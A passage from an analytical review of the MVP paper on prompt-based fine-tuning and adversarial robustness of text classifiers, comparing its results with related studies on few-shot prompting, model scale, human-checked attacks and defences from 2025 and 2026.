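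Raman and colleagues rejected averaging as the main reason for MVP's robustness because a single template already beats MLP-FT by a wide margin, scoring 35.9% against 28.2% on BoolQ. This shows that averaging is not the only cause. But removing the dense layer without adding a prompt brings at least as large a gain on BoolQ, so the margin is not evidence for task alignment.

The comparison between CLSPrompt and one-template MVP is probably the paper's most direct test of task alignment. Both use the pretrained word-prediction layer and add no random weights. MVP applies that layer to [MASK], as in pretraining, while CLSPrompt applies it to [CLS], where the model never had to predict a word during pretraining. MVP is 0.6 and 1.4 points behind on BoolQ and 1.4 and 0.6 points ahead on AG News, so the two methods are equal on average.

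This comparison is fair only if CLSPrompt did not average over templates, and the paper doesn't report how many templates CLSPrompt used. Raman and colleagues describe CLSPrompt as differing from standard fine-tuning mainly in lacking a random head, which suggests that it classified the plain text. The README for the code of *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* doesn't settle the question, because its one command for all the methods includes the same template file each time, even for MLP-FT, which doesn't need templates. If CLSPrompt averaged over four templates, its 36.5% on BoolQ should be compared with MVP's 42.9%, and predicting the word at [MASK] would add about 6 points.

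### Batch size as another possible cause

The paper reports a batch size of 8 for MVP and 32 for MLP-FT, which further complicates these comparisons. It doesn't give a batch size for the variants, and the README's command sets it to 8 for every method, including MLP-FT. If the variants ran at 8 and MLP-FT at 32, part of the apparent gain from removing the dense layer may come from smaller batches. This would not affect the comparison between those variants and one-template MVP.

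Batch size may also affect robustness. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) found that when language models were trained to withstand synonym swaps, smaller batches made synonym attacks less successful. But smaller batches also made the models more likely to keep their answer when a word was replaced with its opposite, so part of the apparent robustness was insensitivity to meaning.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports a related trade-off in models that connect images with text. Raising the batch size from 256 to 512 or 1,024 improved clean accuracy but reduced the gain in robustness, while batches below 256 made both worse. The results in both papers come from special robust training, so they may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning.

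## Does the advantage hold with other data, larger models and stronger attacks?

The main results use models with at most about 125 million parameters, trained on full datasets and attacked with word swaps and misspellings. MVP keeps its advantage with less training data and on unfamiliar film and product reviews. The advantage seems to shrink to almost nothing in larger models, though the evidence comes from one dataset. None of the attacks used on MVP was designed to beat it.

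### Small training sets

Raman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on random samples of AG News and BoolQ, from 0.05% to 10% of the training set. With 5% of AG News, or about 6,000 items, MVP was roughly as robust as MLP-FT trained on all 120,000. With equal data, the gap between the two methods was widest at 5% to 10%.

With very little data, MLP-FT did no better than guessing on BoolQ (200 examples) and struggled on AG News (60 examples), where MVP learned well from the same number. Batch size may explain part of this. If these runs used the same settings as the main experiments, with at most 20 passes through the data, MLP-FT would get at most 40 updates from 60 examples and MVP at most 160. At the paper's learning rate, 40 updates would leave a new head close to its random starting weights. This doesn't affect the 5% result, because MLP-FT had the full dataset there and received more updates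 per pass than MVP.

A model that is better at a task usually gets more answers right under attack too, so higher robust accuracy may only reflect better learning. Effective robustness accounts for this by comparing robust accuracy between models with the same clean accuracy. If two models both classify 85% of unaltered texts correctly, but one scores 35% under attack and the other 25%, the first is 10 points ahead in effective robustness. Raman and colleagues varied the amount of training data to get models with a range of clean accuracies for each method. At equal clean accuracy, MVP was more robust on both datasets.

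### Few-shot prompting on human-checked attacks

Nookala, Verma and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion about prompts in *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*. They fine-tuned ALBERT-xxlarge, a masked language model with 235 million parameters, on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They trained the few-shot models on 64 examples per class. They then tested all the models on AdvGLUE, a fixed set of altered texts that people had checked for validity.

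The prompted methods included the two from earlier few-shot research. LM-BFF, by Gao, Fisch and Chen, uses one template and adds a few labelled examples to the input. PET, by Schick and Schütze, fine-tunes a separate model for each of four templates and combines their predictions. A variant called iPET also learns from unlabelled texts. Average scores in percent:

| Method | Clean | Under attack | Relative drop |
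|---|---|---|---|
| Classification head, full training set | 91.7 | 59.3 | 35.3 |
| Classification head, few-shot | 66.2 | 50.9 | 23.1 |
| One template (LM-BFF), few-shot | 81.4 | 51.3 | 36.9 |
| Four templates (PET), few-shot | 78.6 | 57.2 | 27.2 |
| Unlabelled texts added (iPET), few-shot | 80.8 | 58.1 | 28.1 |

Nookala and colleagues judge robustness by the relative drop, the share of clean accuracy that a model loses under attack. On this measure, prompting with one template is slightly less robust than full fine-tuning, while four templates or unlabelled data make it more robust. But the relative drop favours weak classifiers, which have less accuracy to lose. The few-shot head has the smallest drop in the table and the lowest accuracy under attack. The fully trained head is more accurate under attack than every few-shot method.

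Raman and colleagues usually give both methods the same data, whereas Nookala and colleagues mainly compare few-shot prompting with a model whose classification head was trained on the full dataset. Even Raman and colleagues' 5% sample of AG News has about 1,500 items per class, more than twenty times as many as the few-shot models were trained on. When Nookala and colleagues raised the number of examples per class from 64 to 256, LM-BFF's score on the altered SST-2 texts rose from 54.1% to 63.1%.

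The attacks also differ. Raman and colleagues ran a new attack on each model, whereas AdvGLUE uses the same texts for every model. Si and colleagues found with saved examples that texts altered to fool one model can be much less effective against another.

Neither difference explains the few-shot results on equal data, where the head and the single template both score about 51% under attack, although the template is 15 points ahead on clean text. Prompting also shows no clear gain in effective robustness. On SST-2, LM-BFF with 256 examples per class nearly matches the fully trained head on clean text (94.7% against 95.2%) but scores 3.7 points lower under attack. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, LM-BFF is 1.8 points ahead under attack despite lower clean accuracy.

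PET scores 5.9 points higher than LM-BFF under attack. This fits the evidence that averaging over templates accounts for much of MVP's robustness, although PET also gains from combining four separately trained models.

### Other datasets

MVP also beats MLP-FT on the two datasets that Raman and colleagues added in the published version. Its average lead over the four attacks is 9.7 points on DBPedia14 and 5.8 on MRPC. They suggest that the gain is larger on DBPedia14 because it has 14 classes, but BoolQ has only two classes and a gain of 11.3 points.

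On these datasets, Maini and co-authors compared MVP with only one other defence, one-step adversarial training (MLP-FT + Adv), so the claim that MVP outperforms the more elaborate defences on five datasets is supported by results on only three. Plain MVP beats MLP-FT + Adv by 1.6 points on DBPedia14 and 3.4 on MRPC. MVP + Adv does much better than MLP-FT + Adv on DBPedia14, scoring 82.7% against 56.1% under TextFooler.

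Raman and colleagues also tested the methods on unfamiliar data without any attack. They trained separate RoBERTa models on 1,000 examples from each of five sentiment datasets: SST-2, IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes, Movie Rationales and Amazon Polarity. They tested each model on all five. They report an average of 89.65% for MVP, 2 points above MLP-FT and 1.3 above LPFT, the variant that fits the output layer before fine-tuning the whole model.

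Maini and co-authors describe these figures as averages over 20 transfers from one dataset to another, but the averages also include five tests in which models were trained and tested on the same dataset. Without those five, the averages are 89.2% for MVP, 87.4% for LPFT and 86.7% for MLP-FT. Excluding them increases MVP's lead because the three methods score almost equally on those tests. MVP beats MLP-FT in all 20 transfers and LPFT in 18.

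The transfers are fairly easy, though, because four of the datasets consist of film reviews. Only the eight transfers to or from Amazon's product reviews involve a change of subject. SST-2 also takes its sentences from the Rotten Tomatoes collection, and all three methods scored higher on SST-2 after training on Rotten Tomatoes than after training on SST-2 itself.

Raman and colleagues attribute MVP's lead over LPFT to task alignment. Their description of the training settings implies that MVP averaged over four templates here too, so the lead could have the same cause as in the attack tests. Nookala and colleagues warn against inferring one kind of robustness from another. Earlier studies had found few-shot prompting more robust than full fine-tuning on naturally different data, but that advantage did not hold on the altered texts Nookala and colleagues tested.

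### Larger models

Raman and colleagues recommend MVP for models of any size, but they tested none above 1 billion parameters. Each of their attacks took about a day on one graphics processor, and they thought practical attacks on much larger models would be extremely hard to develop.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, provide the closest comparison at larger sizes. They fine-tuned six OPT models, which predict the next word as GPT-2 does, to classify IMDB reviews. One version of each model had a classification head, and the other answered with the word "positive" or "negative". The attack replaced words with near-synonyms and used the model's gradients to choose them. Results in percent:

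| Model size | Clean, head | Clean, word | Robust, head | Robust, word | Attack success, head | Attack success, word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 90.7 | 86.2 | 62.2 | 66.4 | 31.5 | 23.0 |
| 350 million | 91.5 | 85.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 | 27.4 | 19.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 93.2 | 92.3 | 76.2 | 75.2 | 18.2 | 18.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 93.7 | 92.0 | 77.0 | 76.5 | 17.8 | 16.8 |
| 6.7 billion | 94.2 | 94.1 | 77.7 | 78.6 | 17.6 | 16.4 |
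| 13 billion | 94.3 | 94.3 | 78.8 | 80.2 | 16.4 | 15.0 |

Attack success is the share of correct predictions that the attack overturns. At 125 million parameters, it is 8.5 points higher with a head than without one. At 1.3 billion parameters and above, the two versions are within 1.4 points of each other on both attack success and robust accuracy, and the version with a head is slightly more robust in some cases.

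Yang and colleagues think the attack can more easily find the best direction for its changes through the last layer of a classification head. If so, the head would be weak partly because it suits this attack. Their explanation doesn't show why the difference nearly disappears in larger models. They attribute the lower clean accuracy of the small word-predicting models to their large vocabulary, since these models must pick the right label from all possible words. MVP avoids this difficulty by comparing only the candidate answers.

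The results cover a single dataset, with one figure per model and no measure of variation between training runs. The word-predicting models also used only one prompt, whereas MVP averages over several templates. Two of them have scores identical to those of models that Yang and colleagues tuned with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The word-predicting models were probably not fully fine-tuned, as MVP was, although LoRA changed robust accuracy by less than a percentage point where Yang and colleagues tested it. The attack was also fairly weak. Even the smallest OPT model kept over 60% accuracy, whereas TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 13.6% in Jin and colleagues' tests. A stronger attack might show a difference at larger sizes too.

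Making a model with a classification head larger does not reliably make it harder to fool. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers of up to 14 billion parameters by appending text to the input. On IMDB, one gradient-based attack succeeded almost every time against their smallest model and less than 20% of the time against a 12-billion-parameter one. But in spam detection, one model was easier to fool than another despite having over 50 times as many parameters.

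### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

An attack can change the correct answer to a question, in which case a model that changes its prediction hasn't made a mistake. To see how often this happens, Raman and colleagues showed machine-learning graduate students 250 BoolQ items, 167 altered by TextFooler and 83 originals. The students answered each question from the passage alone, rated their confidence, and judged whether someone had tampered with the text.

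| | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 74% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 75% |
| Judged to be altered | 6% | 29% |

Some altered texts had evidently become misleading or unclear, so the model is probably more robust than its score indicates. The attack changed the model's answer on 27.7% of test items, lowering accuracy from 81.7% to 54.0%. If the 11-point fall in human accuracy means that the correct answer changed in 11% of the altered texts, about 3 of those 27.7 points are not mistakes. With so few items, the 11-point fall is uncertain by about 5 points either way.

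Raman and colleagues say that 47% of the altered texts were either easy to detect or no longer had the original label, which would justify a larger allowance, of about 13 points. But the students also mislabeled 15% of the original texts and suspected 6% of them of being altered, so the 47% includes some errors and suspicions that the alterations didn't cause.

None of this shows that MVP's lead over MLP-FT is larger than reported, because all the altered texts came from successful attacks on MVP + Adv. On BoolQ, TextFooler overturns 52.4% of all MLP-FT's answers and 39.1% of plain MVP's. If 11% of the altered texts were invalid in both cases, correcting for them would add 5.8 points to MLP-FT's score and 4.3 to MVP's, and the lead would shrink slightly. But an attack may have to change more words to fool a robust model and so spoil more texts, in which case the lead would grow. Settling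 this would require people to judge texts that fooled each model.

Nookala and colleagues cite a finding that, in some cases, up to 90% of automatically altered texts were invalid. Human checking, as in AdvGLUE, removes most invalid texts, but a checked set is fixed, so its texts can't be tailored to a new model.

### Attacks tailored to a defence

All four attacks tested on MVP predate it. They adapt to it somewhat, because they query the complete system and search for changes that lower its final averaged score. But they don't use knowledge of the templates or the model's internal workings, and two of them had tight limits on the number of queries. MVP's published scores therefore don't show how it would fare against an attack designed with knowledge of how it works.

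A standard attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, describe an "illusion of robustness" in models whose confidence is badly out of line with their accuracy. If a model is almost 100% confident in every answer, changing one word barely moves its score, so the attack can't identify which changes bring it closer to an error. The model looks robust, although a better search might easily fool it. Raman and colleagues don't report how confident their MVP and MLP-FT models were. The two methods produce scores in different ways, and MVP also received more updates, so this effect could explain part of the gap between them.

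In the tests by Howe and colleagues, attack success also rose steadily with the computation spent on the attack, even against adversarially trained models. When attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker gained, though less against larger models.

### Text classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests with looser limits on the attacker give much lower scores than those in the MVP paper. Wang and Lin ran TextFooler at its default settings on SST-2, and RoBERTa-base's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 7.8%. In the MVP paper, Raman and colleagues report 40.2% for the same model, dataset and attack, probably in large part because they let the attacker change only 10% of the words. A common form of adversarial training raised Wang and Lin's figure only to 8.8%.

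Newer defences do better, but models using them still lose most of their accuracy under attack. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) remove the direction in which each text's word vectors vary most. This raised BERT's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler from 6.3% to 30.4%, well above its accuracy with any of the nine other defences they tried. On Qwen2.5, a newer model that predicts the next word, accuracy rose only from 5.7% to 9.1%.

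Gradient-based attacks also remain effective against fine-tuned classifiers. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, attacked BERT and RoBERTa models that detect toxic comments and succeeded on 33% to 69% of the test texts. They describe the models' accuracy under attack as near zero, but seem to have counted only the texts on which the attack had worked. Switching off a single attention head, an internal component unrelated to the classification head, restored up to 70 points of accuracy on those texts. However, the texts had been altered to fool the original model, and a new attack on the modified model could lower its accuracy again.

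Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that score texts for search engines or for training chatbots. Training against word changes often gave little protection against inserted sentences, and vice versa. They also found that models can look more robust than they are when attacks are tightly limited, which is a concern for the two query-limited attacks on MVP. Even with their combined defence, word replacements succeeded 97% of the time against the scoring models for chatbot training.

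*JevAdvBench*, a 2026 benchmark, reports that older attacks, such as synonym swaps and similar edits to a single text, "barely move" a newer decision model called Jev. The benchmark therefore focuses on attackers who write the information the model uses to make its decision.

None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 tests MVP as a defence or compares a classification head with a prompt. Wang and Lin left generative models out of their benchmark because the ones they tried, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, were less accurate than BERT and RoBERTa on unaltered text. Comparing a head with a prompt is still relevant to current practice, since Tamber and colleagues replaced the word-prediction layer with a new, untrained one in two of their three kinds of model.
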